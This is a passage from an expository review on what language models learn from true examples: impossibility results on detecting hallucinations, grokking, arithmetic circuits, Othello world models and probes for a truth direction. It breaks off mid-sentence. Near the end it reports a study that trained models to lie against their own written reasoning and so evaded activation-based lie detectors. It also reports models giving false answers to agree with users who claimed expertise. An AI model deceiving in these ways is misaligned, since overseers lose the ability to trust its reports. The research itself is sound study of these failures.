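A user may need only a warning if a model produces falsehoods, rather than a complete account of what is true. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved that providing this warning is as hard as identification. Their detector reads true statements, as in Gold's game, and can also check whether any given statement is among the model's possible outputs. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether all the model's possible outputs are true.

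A learner that can identify the set of true statements can easily be turned into a detector of false outputs. At step t, the detector takes the learner's current guess at that set and checks the first t statements on a fixed list of all possible statements. It raises an alarm if the model can output any of those t statements that is not in the guess. Once the guess is right, the detector raises no false alarms, and it eventually reaches a false output if there is one.

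Conversely, a learner with a working detector can identify the true set. It treats each candidate as if it were a model's set of possible outputs. At step t, it takes the first t candidates, discards those that lack an example it has read, runs the detector on the rest and guesses the first one that passes. Among the candidates listed before the true set, the examples eventually eliminate any that lack a truth, and the detector eventually rejects any that contain all the truths along with some falsehoods. The true set is then the first one left.

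Detection from true statements alone is therefore impossible for any class without tell-tales. Suppose a model can output, for every number n, the statement "You may borrow n books from the library." A detector that sees only true statements can't reliably determine whether the model is wrong, because it would have to determine whether the library has a limit. Detection is always possible with correctly labelled statements, because the detector only has to raise an alarm if the model can output a statement labelled false.

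Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is limited because their result assumes labels that are always correct and eventually cover every statement. Human raters label a tiny fraction of possible statements and make mistakes, as in the ketchup smoothie case.

The impossibility also depends on the model having infinitely many possible outputs. For a single statement, a detector can answer "false" until the statement appears in its examples and "true" afterwards. This rule settles on the right answer for any class, but it is useless in practice because it labels every true statement false until that statement appears. The theorems concern a detector's eventual answers, so they don't determine how well it can classify a statement it has not yet seen.

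### Contrast without direction

Labelled examples differ from positive ones by including falsehoods and by identifying which statements are false. Li and colleagues separated these two differences by studying pairs of items in which exactly one belongs to the true set, with no indication of which. For example, a learner might be told that exactly one of "7 + 5 = 12" and "7 + 5 = 13" is true.

Unlabelled pairs of one true and one false statement fit a hypothesis and its complement equally well. If one hypothesis accepts exactly the true statements and another accepts exactly the false ones, both separate the two statements in every pair. A learner therefore can't tell the two hypotheses apart from any number of such pairs, but could do so from a single labelled statement.

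When all the data are correct, a learner can identify strictly fewer classes from pairs than from positive examples. Suppose there are only two candidates, the set a₁, a₂, a₃, … and the set b₁, b₂, b₃, …, with no members in common. One positive example is enough to identify the right set. But the pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂}, {a₃, b₃}, … fit both candidates however many the learner sees, because each pair contains one member of each set.

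Pairs can link statements to each other, though. If A differs from B in truth value and B differs from C, then A and C have the same truth value, and labeling any one of the three as true or false determines the other two. Pairing a statement with its own denial adds no information, because exactly one of the two must be true.

Logic can sometimes show which side of the boundary is true. Suppose a learner knows that exactly one of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" is true. If the longer statement were true, the shorter one would be too, so the shorter one must be true. But this works only if the learner already knows how "and" works, or considers only boundaries that are consistent with how it works.

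Despite this weakness, pairs can be more robust than positive examples when some data are wrong. Li and colleagues consider a class in which each candidate contains every item except one, the hole. If a list of positive examples may contain one error, the opponent can read out every item, including the hole. That list fits every candidate with one error, so the learner can't find the hole. Every correct pair, by contrast, includes the hole, because it is the only item outside the set. The learner can count how many pairs leave out each item and choose the item with the lowest count. Wrong pairs may leave out the hole, but if there are finitely many of them, every other item's count eventually exceeds the hole's.

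This advantage is not general, because for any fixed number of errors, a learner can identify some classes only from pairs and others only from positive examples. The results suggest that contrast helps when it exposes errors, but a learner usually also needs some other information to tell which side is true.

### Producing true statements without knowing them all

Language models have to produce statements, not name the set of all true ones. A learner generates in the limit if, from some point on, everything it outputs is a member of the true set that it has not read. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can do this from positive examples for every countable class of infinite sets, even when an opponent chooses the order of the examples.

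They illustrate the difference with sequences of whole numbers at equal intervals. Some sequences have a first member, and others continue forever in both directions. The learner can't identify the sequence because it never knows whether smaller numbers are still to come. But once it has read 7 and 12, it can safely output 17, 22, 27 and so on, because every candidate that contains 7 and 12 also contains those numbers.

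In other classes the remaining candidates may have nothing in common beyond the examples, so the general method is more complicated. The learner discards any candidate that lacks any of the examples. It calls a remaining candidate critical if every remaining candidate earlier on the list contains it, so each critical set lies inside the one before. The true set becomes critical permanently once the examples have eliminated the earlier candidates that don't contain it. At each step the learner works through more of the list and outputs a member of the last critical set it has found, choosing one that hasn't appeared among the examples. From some point on, that set is either the true set or a subset of it, so every output is true whether or not the learner knows which it is.

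The subset may keep shrinking, so a learner could end up producing true statements about an ever narrower range of topics. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that, for any class that is not identifiable, a learner given only positive examples cannot avoid falsehoods and still be able to produce every true statement it has not read. Their proof covers any generator that produces text one token at a time, including language models. With negative examples as well, a learner can do both for every countable class.

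A learner can meet weaker standards than covering every truth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Fan Wei covers at least half of the true set, measured along a fixed ordering of its members. No algorithm can guarantee more without repeating the examples it was given, because the opponent may present the other half itself.

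A real corpus also leaves out most truths. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, studied opponents who never reveal part of the set. If the opponent reveals almost nothing, the best known guarantee of coverage is close to zero for a learner that must eventually stop making errors. But if the learner may keep making errors at a rate that falls towards zero, it can cover almost the whole set.

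A model doesn't need negative examples to produce new true statements, and may not need them to produce a wide range of true statements. Negative examples matter most when the model must cover every true statement and produce no false ones. These results are theorems about what is possible in the limit, and they don't establish how often a trained model is wrong about rarely mentioned facts. Separate statistical results give lower bounds on that error rate.

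### Learning from what never appears

Gold's opponent can delay an informative example for any length of time, but people don't write this way. If a library has no borrowing limit, somebody will probably mention borrowing 40 books eventually. A learner could therefore treat the absence of a statement as indirect negative evidence, a sign that the statement is probably false.

Suppose the learner knows that if there were no limit on borrowing, half of the statements it reads would be about borrowing more than 30 books. Without a limit, the chance that 20 statements drawn at random would all be about 30 books or fewer is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If the learner sees 20 such statements, it can reasonably conclude that there is a limit. But if people hardly ever talk about borrowing more than 30 books even when it is allowed, the same 20 statements are almost no evidence of a limit.

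As Kalavasis and colleagues recount, Angluin showed in 1988 that if a class of sets is unidentifiable in Gold's game, drawing examples independently at random doesn't make it identifiable when the learner doesn't know the probabilities. Every learner fails with probability at least one third for some set in the class and some way of sampling from it. This is true even if we consider only sampling methods that a computer program could carry out. Kapur and Bilardi's *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input* showed that, without assumptions about the probabilities, the families a learner can identify with probability above one half are exactly those it can identify from any list of examples.

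Under a modest assumption, a learner can find the boundary from true examples alone. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) assumes that the learner can calculate, for each string in each candidate set, a positive lower bound on the string's probability if that set is the true one. The learner can then identify the true set with probability one, for any family of sets that a program can list and check. Suppose it knows that, if there were no borrowing limit, "You may borrow 31 books" would make up at least one statement in 2³¹, or about one in 2.1 billion. The chance of not having read it after 10 billion random statements would then be at most about 1%. The sentence's absence can therefore serve as evidence in place of a label, although a single example labelled false would have settled the matter.

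The cognitive scientist Nick Chater and the computer scientist Paul Vitányi took a different approach in 2007, which *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) explains. They assume only that some computable process generates the text. Their learner prefers the hypothesis that minimizes the combined length of the hypothesis and the text encoded with it. Likelier sentences get shorter codes. English speakers say "He's taller than she is" but not "He is taller than she's". A rule that allows "is" to be contracted everywhere is simpler to state, but it gives probability to sentences that nobody says, which leaves less for the sentences people do say and makes their codes longer.

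Suppose the general rule gives the short form a probability of 0.1 in places where speakers always use the long one. The long form then gets 0.9 instead of 1, so each occurrence takes an extra 0.15 bits to encode. If the exception takes 60 bits to state, adding it saves that many bits after about 400 such sentences. The learner then drops the overgeneral rule without being corrected.

Chater and Vitányi proved a limit on how much this learner overgeneralises. Over an infinitely long text, the expected sum of the probabilities it gives to ungrammatical next words is at most K / ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates text with the right probabilities. For a program of 1,000 bits, that is about 1,443 expected errors over the infinite text. This doesn't contradict Angluin's result, because success here means making better and better predictions, without ever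 having to settle on the right grammar.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) objects that Chater and Vitányi succeed by limiting the kinds of data the learner must handle, and that even then their result doesn't make learning feasible. Hsu and colleagues accept that no computer can run the ideal learner exactly, and leave open how well an approximation would do. With a related method, estimates of how much English a learner would need to learn particular exceptions ranged from a few months' worth to more than a lifetime's. Researchers also disagree about whether children learn language without correction, as Gold assumed.

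The argument applies to next-token prediction more directly than Gold's game does, because training on prediction also lowers the probability of continuations that never occur. If every text has "7 + 5 = 12", for example, training lowers the probability of 13 and 11. However, "ungrammatical" in the theorem means something that the process behind the text would not produce. If writers sometimes put 13, predicting 13 some of the time is not an overgeneralisation, even though 13 is false.

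### Denials and errors in real text

Text also contains direct negative evidence, because people write that things are false. A librarian might write that nobody may borrow more than 30 books, and a teacher might write that 7 + 5 is not 13. These sentences are true, so they count as positive examples, but each one also labels some other statement as false.

This makes the impossibility results less relevant to truth than they first appear. Karbasi and colleagues think of the candidate sets as possible worlds, each of which determines which statements are accurate. Suppose the language includes denials, so that for every statement, each world contains either the statement or its denial, but not both. Then no world can be a proper subset of another. If one were, the larger world would contain a statement that the smaller one lacks, along with the denial of that statement, which it would share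 with the smaller one. Since no world has a smaller one inside it, Angluin's condition holds automatically, and a learner can identify any countable class of such worlds from true statements alone.

The argument assumes that the learner knows what a denial means and eventually reads all the denials it needs. Writers mostly deny what somebody might believe, so a corpus may not include a denial of a particular wrong answer to a sum. Arithmetic needs fewer explicit denials if the learner knows that each sum has only one answer, because it can then read "7 + 5 = 12" as ruling out every other number. But the learner must either learn that rule or start with it.

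False statements in a corpus are a bigger problem. In the class of sets with one hole, a single false example defeats every learner that relies on positive examples. Learning from pairs can also fail. Li and colleagues prove that if the permitted number of wrong pairs grows without bound, however slowly, then for any two hypotheses there is a sequence of pairs that fits both. This holds even if the limit is the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of pairs, which would allow only about three wrong pairs in a trillion.

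These proofs assume that an opponent places the errors where they do the most harm. If errors were scattered at random, correct statements would outnumber them on each point, and a learner could follow the majority. Human errors fall between these two cases, because many writers repeat the same misconception. If most texts assert something false and a few deny it, the learner needs another way to tell which writers are reliable, such as how often they are right about things it can check against other text. Experiments on models trained on a mix of true and false statements can test whether networks learn to do this.

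## Does a model trained to predict arithmetic or game records learn the rules?

Researchers can test what a network learns from true examples alone by training it in a small domain with known rules, such as a table of sums or the records of a board game. The network learns only to predict existing examples, and training does not penalise wrong outputs that it generates itself. Most of this work uses examples without errors, so it doesn't show what happens when wrong answers are mixed in.

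### Addition on a circle

The clearest case of a learned rule comes from a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to add whole numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, a sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0, so 100 + 25 gives 12. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of its training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

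Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It treats each number as a position on a circle, so that adding a number means turning by a certain angle. It uses five circles at once. Going up by one turns the circle by k/113 of a full turn, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. For 7 + 5, the steps are:

1. On the circle with k = 14, each unit is a turn of about 44.6°. The number 7 is therefore at 312.2° and the number 5 at 223.0°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
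2. Later parts of the network combine these with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar one for the sine. Here this gives 0.672 × (−0.731) − (−0.741) × (−0.682) = −0.997, which is the cosine of 175.2°, the position of 12.
3. Each possible answer gets a score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The answer 12 scores 1, while 11 and 13 score 0.71. But eight units are almost a full turn on this circle, so 4 and 20 score 0.998.
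4. The network adds the scores from all five circles. If the circles count equally, 12 gets a total of 5, while 4 and 20 get about 1.4 and 11 and 13 get about −2.

The procedure works equally well for sums that were not in the training data. To check that the network depended on it, the researchers removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies the procedure uses made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

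The network also developed the rule long before its test accuracy rose. For about 1,400 passes it memorised its training sums. It then gradually built the trigonometric procedure, and from about pass 9,400 it lost the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a common training setting that keeps shrinking the network's weights. The trigonometric procedure solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks never generalised. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes two competing families of circuits for this task, one that memorises and one that generalises. With enough training data, accuracy on seen and unseen sums rose together.

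The network learned this procedure without any contrastive signal, from data that gave one correct answer for each sum.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network trained to multiply modulo a prime number uses exponents to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplication had seemed to work differently from addition, and less interpretably, because researchers found a mixture of all frequencies inside the networks. The paper attributes this to a method of analysis suited only to addition. A suitable method reveals the same kind of circular procedure for multiplication. A researcher who finds no rule in a network may therefore have looked for it in the wrong form, and this risk is greater in larger models.

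### Two accounts of addition in language models

The training text of a general language model contains only scattered sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three such models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. The models' internal states for the numbers lay roughly on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Position along the line reflects a number's size, and position on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers reflects its last digit.

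To check that the models use this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state during a calculation. For example, they could run GPT-J on 30 + 25, replace its state for 30 with the helix's approximation of the state for 40, and measure how much the score for 65 rose. At the most effective layer, the helix raised the score for the new sum by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the real state and 3.09 for a polynomial approximation. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

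In GPT-J, some middle layers turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and later layers convert that helix into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the helices, but they suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network.

This way of representing numbers is common. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares eight models from three families and finds that the same 63 frequencies dominate their representations of numbers. It also links more precise wave patterns to fewer arithmetic errors.

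*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concludes instead that the models it studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, none fine-tuned on arithmetic. The researchers patched individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama 3-8B to compute its answers. Many of these neurons act as heuristics, responding to a simple pattern in the numbers and raising the scores of answers that fit it. One responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, which helps with 226 − 68 = 158. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic.

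They then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other problems. More of the heuristic neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than the ones it got right, but those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less in total. In Pythia, the researchers found that the heuristics built up gradually and were the main source of correct answers at every stage they examined, with no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

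The two accounts are more compatible than they look. A neuron that reads the period-10 circle would respond to sums with a particular last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic about remainders. Heuristics can also combine to implement a rule. If one group of neurons makes answers from 150 to 159 more likely and another does the same for answers ending in 8, only 158 is made more likely by both. A complete set of such neurons would get every sum in its range right, including sums that never appeared in the training text. Calling the neurons heuristics therefore doesn't settle whether the model as a whole relies on a shortcut.

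Researchers still disagree about how much of the calculation the helix explains. Nikankin and colleagues consider wave-like features only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods. Their helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models. In any case, GPT-J got about a fifth of these sums wrong, so at best it has an unreliable version of the rule.

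The helix may also matter less in newer models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) identified the part of a model's internal state that determines its numerical answer. The most wave-like directions accounted for 84% of that part's effect in Llama 3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B. Gemma's numbers still had a common structure across typed sums and pictures of sums. After a rotation and a rescaling, the researchers could use what they had learned from either format to change the answers in the other, with 91.4% of the full effect. This Gemma model had further training on instructions, so the result is weaker evidence about what prediction alone produces.

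### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three base Llama 3 models use some of the same neurons for arithmetic in equations, word problems and code. They identified the most important neurons for each format separately, and a compact group mattered in all three. Switching off this group quickly ruined the models' arithmetic, while switching off as many random neurons had little effect. If the models had learned separate surface regularities for each format, they should have used different neurons for each.

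The models were still sensitive to format. Llama 3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in Python code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

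This is good evidence that the formats share the later stages of the calculation. It is weaker evidence that the model had the right procedure available in the failed run, because the copied activations came from a successful run and may already have encoded the right answer. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same categories of heuristic in all three formats, although the categories overlapped substantially. The results are evidence against the model memorising each format separately, but they don't show whether the shared neurons amount to a general rule for addition.

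### Unfamiliar symbols and longer numbers

The studies of Llama 3 used numbers below 1,000 because the model treats each of them as a single token. A longer number takes several tokens, so the model has to carry from one group of digits to the next. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found that Llama 3-8B-Instruct was 97.29% accurate at adding numbers with one to six digits. There are about 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, so the model can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction of them. In tests with three-digit numbers, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's activations at layer 19 of 32 whether a column produced a carry. The classifier's accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses this information. The model had also had instruction training, so its ability to add may not come from predicting text alone.

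Other tests keep the rules of addition but replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols. Yan cites work from 2025 in which models that were good at ordinary addition did poorly on this kind of test. Some also gave different answers to A + B and B + A. A person who can add might also be slow with new symbols, but wouldn't expect the order of the numbers to change the result. The models' procedures were evidently tied, at least partly, to familiar digits.

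The accuracy figures for ordinary sums are out of date as measures of what language models can do, because today's leading models solve far harder mathematics. But developers have also rewarded these models for correct answers, which can improve skills such as multiplication, and the models can write out intermediate steps. Their success therefore doesn't show what prediction alone teaches, and the older base models remain useful evidence on that question.

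### A board inside a move predictor

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. So whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs across the board, which a list of moves doesn't record. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, taken from 20 million games of random legal moves. Each square had its own token, and the network was given no information about the rules or the layout of the board.

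In games it had not seen, Othello-GPT gave the highest probability to an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the colour of each square from the network's activations. At the best layer, its error rate was about 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a similar probe on a network with random weights. Simpler linear probes had error rates above 20%, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found linear representations of the board in the same network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello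 World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output showed one disc in a different colour. The predicted moves changed to match. The new predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions when judged against the altered board. The method also worked for boards that can't occur in a legal game, where the average was 0.06. The network had therefore learned to track the board without being shown it, and to use it even for positions outside its training data.

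Othello-GPT may still compute legal moves through many small patterns, as language models seem to do for sums. Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found this in Othello-GPT. On a board of 64 squares, a large enough set of patterns could cover every case.

### Accurate predictors with an incoherent map

Predicting legal moves can be easy without any knowledge of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

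They therefore proposed two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same situation. The distinction test checks whether the model identifies continuations that are valid after only one of two histories that lead to different situations.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. The three training sets contained shortest routes, routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and random walks. All the models almost always predicted a possible next turn, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starts and destinations. The researchers also tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on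 random games and one on about 110,000 championship games.

| Training examples | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes or games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

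A perfect model would score 1 on both tests. The last column shows what happened when the researchers replaced one in ten of a model's steps with a random legal one. The models trained on purposeful routes or games soon took streets that don't exist or made illegal moves, while those trained on random routes or games continued almost without error.

Even the random-walk model did not have a coherent map. The researchers drew the map that best fitted its routes, and it included streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to true routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

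Some of the low scores are due more to the training data than to a mistaken map. The tests treat the model as allowing a turn only if it gives that turn a probability above 1%. Most legal turns are rarely part of a shortest route, so a model that predicts such routes well should give those turns a low probability, which lowers its distinction score. The same is true of legal but foolish moves in championship Othello. But this doesn't explain the impossible streets or the failures after detours.

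The variety of the examples seems to matter more than their number. The routes with altered street lengths supplied 14 times as many tokens as the shortest routes, but the model trained on them scored about the same, even though it was larger. Random walks supplied less than three times as many tokens as the altered routes and gave far better results. They include situations that no efficient route does, so a model needs more of the map to predict them.

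Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistencies when they asked chat models to solve puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, its judgements about further clues were consistent in only 21% of the situations tested. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, and this figure does not measure their consistency.

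### Orbits without gravity

Predicting a set of observations may not require knowing the rule behind them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested this with a model trained on the paths of planets, which it learned to predict accurately. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point, reasoning that a model that had learned Newton's mechanics would extend these examples correctly. When they searched for a formula that described the model's force predictions, they found a nonsensical law rather than Newton's law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance.

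*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) relates this result to the difference between Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, and Newton, who explained them by a force. A model that fitted ellipses to a planet's past positions could predict its next position very well without representing the force. The model would have a rule about orbits, but that rule would be little help in answering a question about forces.

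Training on prediction favours the simplest pattern that predicts the examples well. In modular addition, that pattern was the rule, because the examples were correct and covered nearly a third of all cases, and memorising them would have taken larger weights. Under such conditions, training on prediction alone can teach a model a rule. For planetary motion and efficient taxi routes, a simpler pattern predicted the data about as well as the law of gravity or the street map would have, so accurate prediction did not guarantee that the model had learned either.

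## Do models trained only on text separate true statements from false ones?

The networks that learned modular addition and Othello were trained on correct examples from a single narrow domain, so they did not need a feature shared by true statements on every subject. Researchers have looked for such a feature inside language models, and have also trained models on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to find out which kind the models treat as more probable.

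### Finding a truth direction

A network's activations at one point in its computation are a list of several thousand numbers, or a position in a space with that many dimensions. A truth direction is a direction in this space along which true and false statements separate. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for one in three Llama 2 models of different sizes, using simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Their simplest probe works as follows:

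1. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at its full stop, in one of the middle layers.
2. Average the activations for the true statements, and separately for the false ones.
3. Subtract the false average from the true one. The difference is the direction.
4. Classify a new statement by how far its activations lie along that direction from the midpoint.

In a two-dimensional example, the average is (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The direction from the false average to the true one is (2, 0), and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new statement at (2.5, 4) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 3). Its score is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, which is positive, so the probe classifies it as true. The researchers need labelled statements to find the direction, but the language model never trains on those labels.

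In the two larger models, probes fitted only on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words. The two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary, so the probes can't have relied on particular words.

The probes might have detected likely text instead of truth, since true statements are often more probable than false ones. Negated statements can distinguish the two, because a false one can be more probable than a true one. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. Probes that Marks and Tegmark fitted on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones in datasets where the false statements were more probable.

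Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction affects what the model writes. They asked the models to label statements TRUE or FALSE, and added the direction to the activations for false statements. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction fitted on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 on the Spanish statements. But the direction fitted on likely text scored 0.70, even though it classified statements badly, and they could not explain why. A strong effect on the output is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

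### What else the probe might detect

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied an earlier probing method to a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. Their probes correctly classified about 82% of a set of scientific statements, but only 37% to 41% of the negated versions. A probe that detects whether the words in a statement belong together would make this mistake, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" also belong together in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Training the probes on both the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%.

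They also tried a method that uses no labels, only statements paired with their negations. It looks for a probe whose outputs for the two statements differ and add up to 1. The resulting probes mostly detected the word "not", and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. As with unlabelled pairs in Gold's game, contrasting two statements doesn't show which one is true, and here it didn't even ensure that the probe was responding to truth. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, extracts a direction from closely matched true and false statements without labels, but somebody still has to specify which end of it corresponds to true statements.

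Levinstein and Herrmann object more broadly that people can only label statements whose truth they can establish. The true statements in such a set are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties would score as well as one that detected truth. The labels can also be doubtful. One dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which leaves out balance. Marks and Tegmark accept that their results don't distinguish truth from common belief.

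Later work goes further towards answering the objection about negation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a probe at every layer of a 32-layer instruction-trained Llama model. In layers 4 to 10, probes fitted on plain statements labelled almost all true negated statements false and almost all false ones true. By the middle layers, they classified both plain and negated statements correctly. The model apparently first represents something like whether the city and country belong together, and only later takes "not" into account. This shows that a probe fitted without negated statements can classify them correctly, but it doesn't explain the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they used late layers.

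The same study found that probes fitted on simple arithmetic or counting problems did worse on harder ones. A probe fitted on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, also worked well on statements about cities, which suggests that the model represents correct sums and correct facts partly in the same way. But probes fitted on one operation did much worse on expressions with two or three. Probes also failed when the model had to count how many of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe fitted on lists of two cities ranked a true statement above a false one only 57% of the time on these longer lists, while a probe fitted on the longer lists did so 82% of the time. The model therefore represented some information about correctness on the longer lists, but not along the direction that the two-city probe used.

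### Before and after later training

For simple facts, a Llama model developed a feature that separates true statements from false ones without training that contrasts true and false outputs. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base model with its fine-tuned and instruction-trained versions. Probes fitted on the base model classified 77% to 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic. The same probes scored 81% to 99% on the instruction-trained model, within four percentage points of probes fitted on that model itself. Later training did greatly change the direction linked to refusing harmful requests. The feature that separates the statements may be truth or something close to it, such as common belief.

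Later training can change how this feature relates to what the model writes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied answers that a model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes fitted on other kinds of truth ranked honest answers above these false ones 74% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter base model, but only 62% in the chat version. One probe fitted on all the kinds of statement together worked well on every kind, so they shared a direction. But pushing the model along it made answers slightly worse, while pushing along directions specific to one subject improved them. The model may represent truth in general without using that representation to choose its answers.

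Probes are also unreliable when a model hides what it represents as true. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to say the opposite of beliefs that appeared in their written reasoning. Detectors based on activations worked well on models that had only been told to lie, but much worse on the trained models. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

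### Why predicting text would produce such a direction

A base model would learn to represent truth only if doing so helped it predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that it does help, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

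One test of whether false claims cluster in text used a collection of articles in which annotators had labelled each event as real or not. About 2.1% of the events were labelled as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. However, annotators usually base such labels on whether the article presents the event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting didn't take place would count as containing a false event. The figures therefore show that denials cluster in some articles, which is only weak evidence that false claims do.

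The researchers then built a very simple version of the situation. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct in a fixed proportion of texts and random in the rest, and no label shows which texts are correct.

Suppose that 80% of the texts are correct. A model that ignores the first pair can do no better than give "British" a probability of about 0.8 every time. A model that checks the first pair can give "British" a probability near 1 after "Paris" and near 0 after a wrong capital. If ρ is the proportion of correct texts and there are many possible attributes, checking lowers the average loss on the last token by

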